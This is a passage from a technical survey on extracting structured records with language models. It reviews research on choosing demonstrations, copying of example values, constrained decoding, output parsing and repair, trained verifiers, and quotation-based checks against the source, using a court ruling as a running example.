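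The labels in the examples need not be perfect. *PICLe* (2024) found that examples with some wrong labels still helped, as long as the listed entities were somewhat related in meaning to the text.

Demonstrations can also show the model when to return null. Suppose the prompt for the traffic-accident ruling begins with another injury ruling that awards money only for a physical disability and moral damage, followed by its record, which has null in both psychological fields. A developer would hope that this example makes null more likely. To use made-up numbers, if the probability of null rose from 0.4 to 0.85, software that samples tokens would invent a percentage in 15% of runs instead of 60%.

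An example that only shows a filled field may lead the model to fill that field even when the text has no value for it. After a demonstration that marked Columbus as a location, GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location in a sentence about the price of a rare Hendrix song. *GPT-3 Powered Information Extraction for Building Robust Knowledge Bases* (2024) also reports that few-shot prompting worked poorly on sentences that contained nothing to extract.

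### Retrieving similar examples

A retrieval system builds a separate prompt for each new document:

1. An embedding model converts every labelled document $x_i$ in the pool into a vector $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The same model converts the new document into a vector $q$.
3. A program computes the cosine similarity between $q$ and each $e_i$ and keeps the $k$ documents with the highest values:

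$$\text{sim}(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

4. The program puts these documents in some order, for example with the most similar one last.
5. It writes the prompt: the instruction and schema, the $k$ documents with their correct records, and the new document.

Similar sentences do not always make useful examples. Wang and colleagues point out that "he is a soldier" closely resembles "John is a soldier" but contains no name, so they also tried comparing words instead of sentences. They fine-tuned a tagger for the task, used it to produce a vector for each word, and retrieved the training sentences whose words best matched those in the new sentence. The table gives results for CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text.

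| Choice of examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.0 | 68.7 | 72.6 |
| Similar sentences | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| Similar words | 88.5 | 91.4 | 90.0 |

With only two or four examples, retrieval did worse than random choice. If the new sentence had no entity, its nearest neighbours usually had none either, which led to the formatting failure described above.

Wan and colleagues adapted the search for examples to relation extraction. One version rewrote each sentence before embedding it, so that "He has a sister Lisa" became a sentence about the relation between "He" and "Lisa". A stronger version used embeddings from PURE, a small model fine-tuned to classify relations. The table shows F1 on four datasets and the share of entity pairs in each that have no relation.

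| Dataset | Pairs with no relation | GPT-3, random examples | GPT-3, similar sentences | GPT-3, examples found with PURE | PURE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 17% | 70.0 | 79.9 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| TACRED | 79% | 32.5 | 33.5 | 72.1 | 69.7 |
| SciERC | 90% | 17.9 | 21.0 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| ACE05 | 96% | 9.0 | 6.3 | 68.7 | 70.1 |

GPT-3 did worse with random examples when more pairs had no relation, because it tended to assign one anyway. The random sets may have encouraged this, since the researchers balanced their labels even though most real pairs had no relation. On ACE05, GPT-3 did even worse when the examples were retrieved for their similarity to the input sentence.

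The examples found with PURE largely solved the problem, but PURE alone scored almost as well. Adding GPT-3 raised the score by at most 2.4 points and lowered it by 1.4 on ACE05. If PURE places a new pair among training pairs with no relation, the prompt fills up with null examples, and GPT-3 can copy their label. Most of the accuracy therefore probably came from PURE, which was fine-tuned on between 6,500 and 121,000 labelled examples. A team with that much data may not need a few-shot prompt.

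The researchers also had GPT-3 explain why each example had its label, including why a null example fitted none of the relations. These explanations added about two points when retrieval was weak and less than one when it was strong. Newer retrievers still search by relation. The one in *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) uses contrastive learning, which moves examples of the same relation closer together and others further apart.

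### Variety, structure and wrong answers

The nearest neighbours of a document often resemble one another. The five rulings most similar to the traffic-accident case might all lack a psychological claim, and the model would never see how to fill those fields. One common remedy is to pick examples one at a time and score each candidate $x$ by

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(x, q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(x, s)$$

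where $S$ contains the examples already chosen and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between similarity to the new document and variety.

In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) looked for examples with varied grammar. Each test in their main dataset gives five possible relations, one example sentence for each, and a new sentence with two marked names. In 97% of cases none of the five relations holds. To add four or nine examples per relation without new human labelling, the researchers had a model paraphrase the original sentence or write new sentences, or they searched 2.3 million web sentences for similar ones.

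One search compared whole sentences using SBERT, a standard embedding model, while the other compared only the grammatical path between the two names. For example, one sentence says that Buckley, "who is of both Native American and Scottish descent", delivered a sermon. The path from Buckley to Scottish runs through "descent" and does not include the sermon. A hybrid method pooled written and retrieved sentences and had a model choose among them. The table shows results with four added examples.

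| Added examples | Qwen3-4B precision | Recall | F1 | Qwen3-14B precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 17.8 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 35.4 |
| Paraphrases | 30.8 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.5 | 24.7 | 31.2 |
| Newly written | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| Similar sentences (SBERT) | 24.5 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 33.4 |
| Similar grammar | 23.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 33.3 | 38.6 | 35.8 |
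| Hybrid with similar grammar | 26.6 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

Using paraphrases or SBERT neighbours as examples lowered F1 for both models. Paraphrases show only one way of expressing a relation, which may be why recall fell so far. SBERT often found sentences on the same topic that did not express the relation. The most varied sets were not the best either, because some of their sentences strayed from the relation.

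Searching by grammar most clearly helped the small model, Qwen3-4B. When the hybrid used SBERT instead, its F1 fell two points to 24.6, while that of Qwen3-14B stayed practically the same, at 39.3. On average, only one of the four sentences the hybrid chose came from retrieval. For Gemma3-12B, no method of adding examples beat the single original sentence, and several did worse.

Developers can also choose examples to prevent specific errors. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) describes a prompt for company documents with five hand-picked examples, each aimed at a particular failure. One is a paragraph that contains a rule, an exception and a form, because such passages caused the most extraction errors. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) automates a similar approach for named entities. After the model's first attempt, a program uses statistics from the training data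 to find words that the model has probably mislabelled. It then retrieves short passages in which such a word is part of an entity, next to one, or neither, and the model uses them to revise its answer.

In *C-ICL*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2024) added wrong answers to the prompt. They ran the model on labelled training texts, picked wrong answers that were close to correct, and showed each in the prompt, labelled as wrong and followed by the right answer. In one example, the text says that Harrington taught at Harvard University and the National War College, but the wrong answer lists only Harvard. F1 was higher with these negative examples than without them, but adding too many brought no further gain and sometimes lowered it.

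### How many examples to include

Wang and colleagues found that F1 kept rising as they added examples, until no more fit in GPT-3's prompt. With a newer model, Zhang and Colavizza found that average F1 fell from 0.554 with one random example to 0.542 with three and 0.534 with five. Each example was a whole article, so they suspect that the prompts became too long.

Choosing the articles by similarity made little difference. A single article scored 0.559 when chosen by embedding similarity to the new text and 0.561 when chosen because it shared many distinctive words with it, and neither result was significantly better than random choice. Retrieval produced large gains in GPT-NER, probably because its examples were short sentences, each of which shows very little. A whole article contains many entities and probably conveys most of the conventions whichever article it is.

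One example is not enough to teach a difficult labelling scheme, however. In *An LLM + ASP Workflow for Joint Entity-Relation Extraction* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reached an F1 of 42.8 for entities in scientific abstracts with one example in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data raised this to 61.7. For drugs and their side effects, which involve only two entity types, F1 was already 88.3 with one example, and fine-tuning raised it only to 90.3.

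### Whether demonstrations reduce invented values

Most studies of demonstrations report only F1, which can rise when a model omits fewer items, even if it invents more. Mo and colleagues give the most direct evidence of invention, because they counted the extracted names that did not occur in the text. They compared their method with CodeIE, an earlier few-shot method, running both on CodeLlama 7B.

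| Dataset | F1, CodeIE | F1, with wrong answers | Names not in the text, CodeIE | Names not in the text, with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (entities) | 72.3 | 84.0 | 2,300 | 1,842 |
| ACE04 (entities) | 36.2 | 47.9 | 2,303 | 2,549 |
| CoNLL04 (relations) | 29.4 | 53.3 | 492 | 273 |
| SciERC (relations) | 9.6 | 12.1 | 1,481 | 1,233 |

The number of invented names fell by 17% to 45% on three datasets. On ACE04 it rose by 11% even though F1 improved by almost 12 points, so a better F1 does not guarantee fewer inventions. The counts would include names that the model merely respelled, and the researchers do not say how many names each method returned in total. The results also come from CodeLlama, a model from 2023. Both methods used demonstrations, so the comparison shows that the kind of example matters but does not test whether examples are better than none.

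The precision and recall that Chakma and colleagues report imply that, for every 100 relations in the correct labels, Qwen3-4B returned about 44 wrong ones with a single example and about 74 with the hybrid set. For Qwen3-14B, the number fell from about 87 to about 61. F1 rose by four to five points for both models, but the smaller one improved by finding more relations and the larger one by returning fewer wrong ones. Since 97% of the pairs had no relation, most of the wrong answers were probably for pairs whose correct output was null.

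Adding examples can also replace one kind of error with another. In *InstructIE* (2023), examples greatly reduced spurious relations but increased errors in entity names, such as giving the wrong entity or cutting a name off too early.

Other studies cannot answer the question because of how they were set up. Zhang and Colavizza found that adding an example mainly reduced missed entities and wrong labels, but before scoring, their program discarded any name that did not occur in the text, and their prompt told the model never to return an empty list. Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 positive and negative examples for every field to reduce hallucination. The model agreed with oncologists on 85% to 93% of tumour measurements, but the researchers did not test the prompt without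 the examples. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, a study of pathology reports, infers the risk of hallucination only from precision and recall.

A better test would use documents with absent fields, like those in Usman's experiment, and compare three prompts: one without demonstrations, one whose demonstrations have every field filled, and one whose demonstrations include nulls. It is plausible that a null example prevents the model from inventing values, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies made this comparison.

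### Copying values from the examples

Suppose the demonstration in the traffic-accident prompt is a ruling with a psychological disability of 10%. The prompt then contains an example of the field filled in with the token "10". If this raised the probability of "10" from 0.1 to 0.5 for a ruling that mentions no psychological harm, software that takes the most probable token would write 10%. Someone who saw only the ruling and the record could not tell where the number came from.

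In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) found that models also do this on other tasks, sometimes copying answers from the examples instead of learning the pattern. They used a synthetic task to locate the neurons most responsible, and removing these neurons improved results on a range of other tasks. Developers who access a model through a vendor's interface cannot remove its neurons.

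For extraction, the evidence is anecdotal. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* reports that, during manual prompt testing, models sometimes answered from earlier prompts, especially when the medical notes were similar. Those prompts were earlier messages in a conversation, not demonstrations, but the mechanism may be the same. If so, retrieval could increase the risk because it selects similar documents. It would also make copied values harder to notice, since a similar ruling is likely to contain plausible amounts.

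Some developers write prompts that guard against copying values from the examples. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanned forms, instructs the model to take the structure from the examples and the values from the new image. The model may not copy a value from an example unless the same value is visible in the new form. The benchmark does not compare results with and without this rule.

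A team can measure copying on its own documents by running a prompt twice, changing only a number in the demonstration, say from 10% to 17%. If the output also changes from 10% to 17%, the model has copied the number. Using example values that would never occur in a real document also helps, because a program can then search the finished records for them.

### Order and prompt sensitivity

Three examples can be ordered in six ways, and eight in 40,320. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) cites two biases that help explain why order and choice matter. Models tend to favour the most frequent answer among the examples and the most recent one. For example, a model may be more likely to fill in the psychological disability field if the last example ruling lists a disability there than if it has null.

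Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the two effects on classification and mathematics problems. They drew ten random sets of examples, put each in ten orders and measured the accuracy $a_{i,j}$ for set $i$ in order $j$. With $M$ sets and $P$ orders, the two sensitivities are

$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{std}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,P}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{choice}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\text{std}(a_{1,j},\dots,a_{M,j})$$

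Across 15 models, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order of the examples changed, and 2.3 points when the examples themselves changed. Larger models usually varied less, but GPT-5 nano was among the more sensitive to order, at 2.3 points. The study included none of the leading commercial models. Because the example sets were random, it also does not show how much a good retrieval method would improve accuracy.

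Reordering the examples in a prompt can change individual answers much more than average accuracy. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports a film search request that Llama 3 8B answered correctly under only one of six orders. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

Li and colleagues also tested up to 128 random orders on labelled examples to find good ones. About 250 labelled examples were enough to find an order close to the best. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than an average order on another, so a team would have to repeat the search for each type of document.

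There is little evidence from extraction itself beyond the 5.5 to 10.5 points that Romanov and Niederer cite. In the study by Zhang and Colavizza, the average margin of error over three runs was 0.041 with one random article but 0.012 to 0.015 with a similar one. Choosing by similarity may make results more stable even where it hardly improves them. These figures don't measure how many fields in a record change when the examples do. A team could measure this by keeping the instruction fixed, swapping or reordering the examples, comparing the records field by field, and subtracting the variation between identical runs. Teams that use retrieval have a further reason to do this, because every newly labelled document in the pool can change later prompts without anyone editing them.

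## Constraining and parsing the output

Good demonstrations make a model more likely to return the right format, but they don't guarantee it. A developer who needs a usable record every time can also use constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema while the model generates its output. Alternatively, the developer can let the model generate text without constraints and then use a program to parse the record from it.

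### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding needs a grammar, a set of rules that determines which text may come next. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two tools that compile a schema into such rules. Outlines converts the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite-state machine, which tracks how far the output has progressed. XGrammar compiles a grammar and uses one bit per token to mark whether it is allowed. XGrammar compiled each of 14 schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took several seconds per schema on average, and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex one. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% for four of the five models.

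At each step the software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. In the notation used earlier for document, prompt and record, the rule that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give in *Constrained Decoding* is

$$p_C(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i}) = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i})\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in V_C]}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{v \in V_C} p_\theta(v \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

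where $V_C$ is the set of tokens that the schema allows after the part already written, and $Z_i$ is their total probability.

Suppose a model is about to fill in the psychological disability field for the traffic-accident ruling. The made-up probabilities below show how two schemas change its next token. The quotation mark would begin a phrase such as "not stated".

| Next token | No constraint | Schema allows a number or null | Schema allows only a number |
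|---|---|---|---|
| opening quotation mark | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| null | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Without a constraint, the model declines to give a number 70% of the time, in various forms. If the schema allows null, it declines only 40% of the time, because the mask blocks its most likely way of declining. If the schema allows only a number, the model always makes one up.

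The mask also checks only the next token. Suppose a hospital note describes a fall in a car park, and the schema allows the causes "car accident" and "fall". Without the mask, the model would write "car park fall" with a probability of 0.57, "car accident" with 0.03 and "fall" with 0.40. The mask allows "car" because it begins an allowed value, then blocks "park" and leaves only "accident". As a result, the model writes "car accident" 60% of the time. Sampling from the two allowed answers in proportion to their original probabilities would produce "car accident" only 7% of the time (0.03 out of 0.43). Grammar-aligned decoding methods are designed to approximate this second calculation, which takes too much computation to do exactly.

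Even so, the correct answer "fall" keeps its probability of 0.40. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If $Y^*$ is the correct record and the schema allows it, multiplying the rule over all its tokens gives

$$p_C(Y^* \mid X, P) = \frac{p_\theta(Y^* \mid X, P)}{\prod_i Z_i} \geq p_\theta(Y^* \mid X, P)$$

because no $Z_i$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes the same prompt with and without the constraint, and it counts an answer as correct only if it has the required format. An honest "not stated" in a number field therefore counts as wrong from the start. A required number field with no null breaks the other condition when the document gives no number, since the schema then excludes the correct answer.

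### Recovering the record afterwards

Constrained decoding requires control over how tokens are chosen, which a customer has only if the vendor offers it. Parsing works on any text. A typical parser goes through these steps:

1. It strips wrappers, such as the marks that set off a block of code.
2. It locates the JSON by matching brackets, in case the model added a sentence before or after it.
3. It repairs common syntax errors, such as a comma after the last field or single quotation marks.
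4. It normalises field names and values, for example by ignoring capital letters in names and converting units.
5. It validates the types and checks for required fields.
6. If validation fails, it sends the output and the error message back to a model and requests a correction.

The choice of parser can change a score as much as the choice of model. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt reparsed Llama 3 8B's recorded responses to a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. A strict pattern found the right answer in 35% of the responses, Claude 3 Haiku as the parser found it in 57%, and a small set of looser patterns found it in 61%. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E" for ESSE.

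Retries can recover more outputs. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Haiku rewrite answers that failed to parse, which improved the scores for JSON and for YAML, a similar notation. But a retry starts only when the parser reports an error, so it cannot fix a valid record with a wrong value, as Ray (2026) points out in *The Constraint Tax*.

A retry might lead the model to invent a value. If the model writes "not stated" and receives an error that the field must contain a number, the easiest correction is to supply a number. The retry prompt should therefore repeat that null is correct for missing information, and the schema must allow null.

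### PromptPort: repair and a trained verifier

*PromptPort* (Kotte, 2026) measures the effect of repairing model output on 37,346 short descriptions of photographs, such as "Shot with Canon EOS R5 at f/2.8, ISO 400". Six small open-weight models had to extract the camera, lens and four settings, using null for anything the text did not mention. The strict score rejects any output that is not valid JSON, lacks a field, adds one or contains a value of the wrong type. The repaired score is the F1 after a program cleans up the output, much as in the first four steps above, and fills missing fields with null.

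| Model | Strict | Repaired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.421 | 0.588 | 0.167 |
| StableLM | 0.168 | 0.312 | 0.144 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.134 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.116 | 0.246 | 0.130 |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | 0.398 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.060 |

Most strict failures were harmless. In 35% to 45% of them the model wrapped valid JSON in code fences, and in another 20% to 30% it surrounded the JSON with conversational text. Kotte concludes that extraction fails because models format their output unreliably, not because they lack understanding. The table supports only part of this conclusion, since repair narrowed the gap between the best and worst models only from 0.569 to 0.499, so most of the difference came from the extracted values.

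Kotte then trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, as a verifier to choose among the six models' answers. Given a description and a candidate record, it estimates the probability that each field's value is right. A fixed rule starts with the best single model's record. It keeps a value if the verifier's estimate is high enough, replaces it if another model's value has a clearly higher estimate, and writes null if no value is good enough.

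This raised F1 from 0.745 to 0.890. Someone who knew the right answers and always picked the best available value would have reached 0.896. The rule replaced 23.4% of values, and 87.2% of the replacements were correct. It wrote null in 8.7% of fields, which avoided an error 91.3% of the time. When the verifier was given the record without the description, F1 was 0.695, so it relied on comparing the two. The method also worked fairly well on models left out of the verifier's training. Two verifiers trained on the outputs of only four models scored 0.874 and 0.884 on all six.

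The gain requires running every description through six models and training the verifier on 248,964 labelled examples. A team with that much data could instead fine-tune a small model to do the extraction, but Kotte's comparison doesn't include one. Kotte argues that customers often cannot change a vendor's model, but all six models in the test were open-weight.

Adding three demonstrations to the prompt lowered the best single score from 0.685 to 0.599 under strict parsing and from 0.745 to 0.678 after repair. With the verifier, F1 fell from 0.890 to 0.842. Judging by the reported gaps between models, the lowest strict score rose from 0.116 to 0.184, while the lowest repaired score fell from 0.246 to 0.218. The demonstrations may therefore have helped the weakest model with the format but not with the values. These figures all come from camera data. Kotte tried product descriptions, drug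 doses and citations only as illustrations, and warns that the verifier's thresholds may need adjusting for each domain.

### Fewer missing fields, more wrong values

Constrained decoding can correct a value when only its type is wrong. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 small tasks. Without constraints, schema validity ranged from 79% to 100%. Two constrained decoding tools each raised it to 100% for every model. On a shop receipt, two models had written prices as text, some with a dollar sign. When the constraint allowed only numbers, every value was correct.

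Constrained decoding could not supply content that a model had failed to produce. One task required a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema required only one action. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the metric checked only that the email had a body.

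*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested the combination of prompt and constraint on a larger scale, with 22 open-weight models and 995 synthetic office messages, such as sick-leave requests and IT support tickets. A developer can describe the schema in the prompt, enforce it during generation, or both. A weaker setting, JSON mode, enforces valid JSON but no particular fields. The table adds up the results for all models. Its first and last columns count records, and the middle two count individual errors.

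| Method | Fully correct records | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode only | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema in prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema in prompt, JSON mode | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema enforced only | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema in prompt and enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

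Enforcing the schema works better when the prompt also describes it. Models returned 7,646 correct records when the schema was also in the prompt, compared with 6,129 when it was only enforced.

Adding enforcement to a prompt that already contained the schema almost eliminated unusable outputs and more than halved the missing fields and values. It also added about 6,500 wrong values or extra fields, and the number of fully correct records fell slightly. Some of this increase in errors occurred because enforcement made nearly 1,600 previously unusable outputs readable, so the wrong values in them were now counted.

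But some records did get worse. DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one unusable output without enforcement, and its fully correct records fell from 433 to 364 when enforcement was added. For GPT-4o, included for comparison, the number of records with errors rose from 473 to 555. DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons in prose before it answers, and enforcement may have prevented this, but that would not explain GPT-4o's result. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, with 1.5 billion weights, did benefit. Enforcement reduced its faulty records from 790 to 605 and eliminated omitted fields, which had occurred in 37% of the faulty records.

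Every message in this benchmark was meant to contain all the required values, so the results do not show whether enforcement makes models fill in absent fields.

Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three newer models on their 115 meeting transcripts, with the schema in the prompt each time. The last column shows value accuracy divided by schema validity, which approximates the accuracy of the valid outputs because invalid outputs score zero in their benchmark.

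| Model | Schema enforced | Schema validity | Value accuracy | Accuracy of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 86.0% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 95.6% | 27.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | no | 77.3% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | yes | 86.9% | 21.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 86.9% | 18.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 80.8% | 17.3% | 21.4% |

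Among valid outputs, accuracy changed by less than one point for each model. The small changes in overall value accuracy came almost entirely from changes in the number of valid outputs.

### Whether a required format lowers the quality of answers

Tam and colleagues started a dispute in 2024 over whether strict output formats reduce accuracy. They tested five models of that period, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and found that strict formats often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better. They suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced classification errors.

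One cause was the order of the fields. In the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put "answer" before "reason" in JSON mode. Since a model generates text from left to right, the answer could not draw on the reasoning that followed. Another cause may have been output that could not be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87% of school mathematics problems when the prompt only requested JSON, but 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. The study's error counts show that 60% of this model's JSON answers to these problems failed to parse.

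Kurt, who works for .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use a tool, but did not name the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B. With constrained decoding, accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.78 on mathematics, from 0.73 to 0.77 on last letters and from 0.41 to 0.44 on an object-tracking task. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but it published the code.

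#### The request and the decoder

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separately measured how requesting a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. Six open-weight models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic. Their average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request.

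Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no consistent loss with JSON. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because the model wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 with eleven open-weight models. When the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, constrained decoding generally did at least as well as unconstrained decoding. The most consistent gains came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter puzzle. For extraction, a similar rule might limit a disability to between 0% and 100%. That limit can also hide an error, because a reviewer would notice a disability of 120% but not the plausible number that replaces it.

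Two other results from 2026 contradict this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while requesting JSON had a much smaller effect. Ray tested a task close to extraction, in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry. All the entries were valid with or without schema enforcement, but enforcement during decoding lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Wrong durations alone accounted for 102 of the 104 errors, including a 30-minute request that was entered as 180 minutes.

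These losses do not disprove the theorem. Enforcement can make a correct answer less likely only if it blocks some part of that answer or if something else also changes. In the calendar test, the grammar may have required a different field order or spacing, a difference that a validity check would ignore. Nearly all the errors were of one kind, which also suggests a quirk of that set-up. The proof also assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same, so it does not cover the harm done when a grammar that applies from the first token prevents the model from reasoning in prose.

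Other research also suggests that the effect depends on the task. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which constrained decoding improved the translation of sentences into logic by preventing malformed output. Lee and colleagues also expect smaller losses on simple extraction than on their own reasoning tasks. That seems plausible for copying the 800,000 pesos from the ruling, but less so for deciding whether the expert's or the court's percentage belongs in the record.

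For such decisions, a developer can let the model reason first and constrain only the final record. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but it used about twice as many tokens. Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. A reasoning field in a schema should come before the value it supports. Developers who fine-tune a model can also choose the output format they train it on.

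### What a valid record guarantees

Constrained decoding can guarantee a record's fields, their types and their allowed values, but only if the software supports the whole schema and the model finishes the record. A vendor's setting for enforcing a schema does not always ensure valid output, and GPT-5.4's validity with an enforced schema was 80.8%. Long outputs are especially likely to fail because a token limit can cut them off. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, the schema for research papers has only 16 fields, but a bibliography of more than 100 entries can expand the record to about 25,000 tokens. Only 39% of the outputs for these papers were valid.

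Output in the correct format can still contain false values. A calendar program, for example, would accept the 180-minute meeting. In Usman's experiment, models under constrained decoding invented content in at least 98% of their records, even when the schema let them decline.

Repair can also make an incomplete record look complete. Suppose a model's output for the traffic-accident ruling breaks off just before the moral damage field. The parser closes the bracket and fills the missing field with null, as Kotte's program does. The record now appears to show that the court awarded nothing for moral damage. An insurer would compute a point value of 250,000 pesos instead of about 316,700, and no validation step would report an error.

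An evaluator who uses Contextual AI's benchmark can normally tell a missing field from an explicit null, but not once a parser has filled missing fields with nulls. If the document has no value for the field, the model gets credit for a null it never wrote. With a verifier like Kotte's, null can also mean that the models proposed values but none was convincing enough. A developer can preserve these differences by recording whether the model wrote each null, the parser added it, or the verifier rejected the proposed values. Only the nulls that the parser added need another extraction attempt by default.

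## Checking extracted values against the source

An invented psychological disability of 10% passes any check of format, so a program or a person has to compare it with the ruling.

### Evidence spans

An evidence span is the passage of the source that supports an extracted value. In the simplest check, the model returns a quotation with each value, and a program rejects the value if it cannot find the quotation in the document. The search takes very little computation, although the model has to write more tokens.

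Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, applied this check to 24,588 abstracts of case reports on sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to fill 53 fields per abstract, with a separate request for each field:

1. The model received the abstract, one question and, for a category field, the allowed labels.
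2. It returned an answer with a quotation, or an "unknown" or empty answer if the abstract did not mention the matter.
3. A program checked that the labels were allowed and that the quotation occurred in the abstract, ignoring capital letters and spacing.
4. If a check failed, the program sent the error message back to the model, which had three attempts in all.
5. If the last attempt failed too, the program left the field out of the record and logged the error.

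The log records failed extractions separately from fields that the abstract does not mention. Only 0.5% of fields failed, but 20.8% of abstracts had at least one failure. In 60.9% of the failures, the quotation did not appear in the abstract. The extraction used about 890 tokens per field, partly because every request repeated the abstract.

Two medical reviewers checked the answers for 100 abstracts. All 1,115 non-empty answers had passed the quotation check, but 56 (5%) were wrong, including 34 in fields that should have been empty. The model got 73 of 74 answers right for age at diagnosis, but only 27 of 39 for the location of the primary tumour. Reichenpfader and colleagues explain that a real quotation may describe a different tumour or only background information. The reviewers did not check whether the empty fields should have been filled, so the study does not measure how much the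 model omitted.

The example ruling shows how such errors pass the check. Suppose the model enters a psychological disability of 10% and quotes "The expert assessed a physical disability of 12%". The quotation appears in the ruling, so the program accepts the value. A stricter program would also require the number to appear in the quotation, which would catch this error. But if the model enters 800,000 pesos under psychological compensation and quotes "800,000 pesos for moral damage", the value passes both checks. Catching that error requires interpreting the quotation. If the model wrongly returns null for moral damage, there is no quotation to check.

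Such misplacement may be common. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on invoices and advertising orders. They found 85% to 98% of the extracted values somewhere on the page, but only 52% to 64% matched the correct record. Some of the gap probably comes from strict matching of names and addresses. In other cases the model picked the wrong item, such as the time of printing instead of the date of issue.

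Developers also have to decide how closely a quotation must match. The program in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) first looks for an exact match, then slides a window along the document and accepts a similarity above 0.85. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the quotation and window. Since the window is 50 characters longer than the quotation, a 300-character quotation with one wrong digit would still score about 0.92 and pass. For amounts and dates, a separate exact comparison of the digits is safer. The document text can also be faulty. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, converting PDFs to text destroyed 6.7% of the parameters in the PDFs.

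#### Asking again with only the quotation

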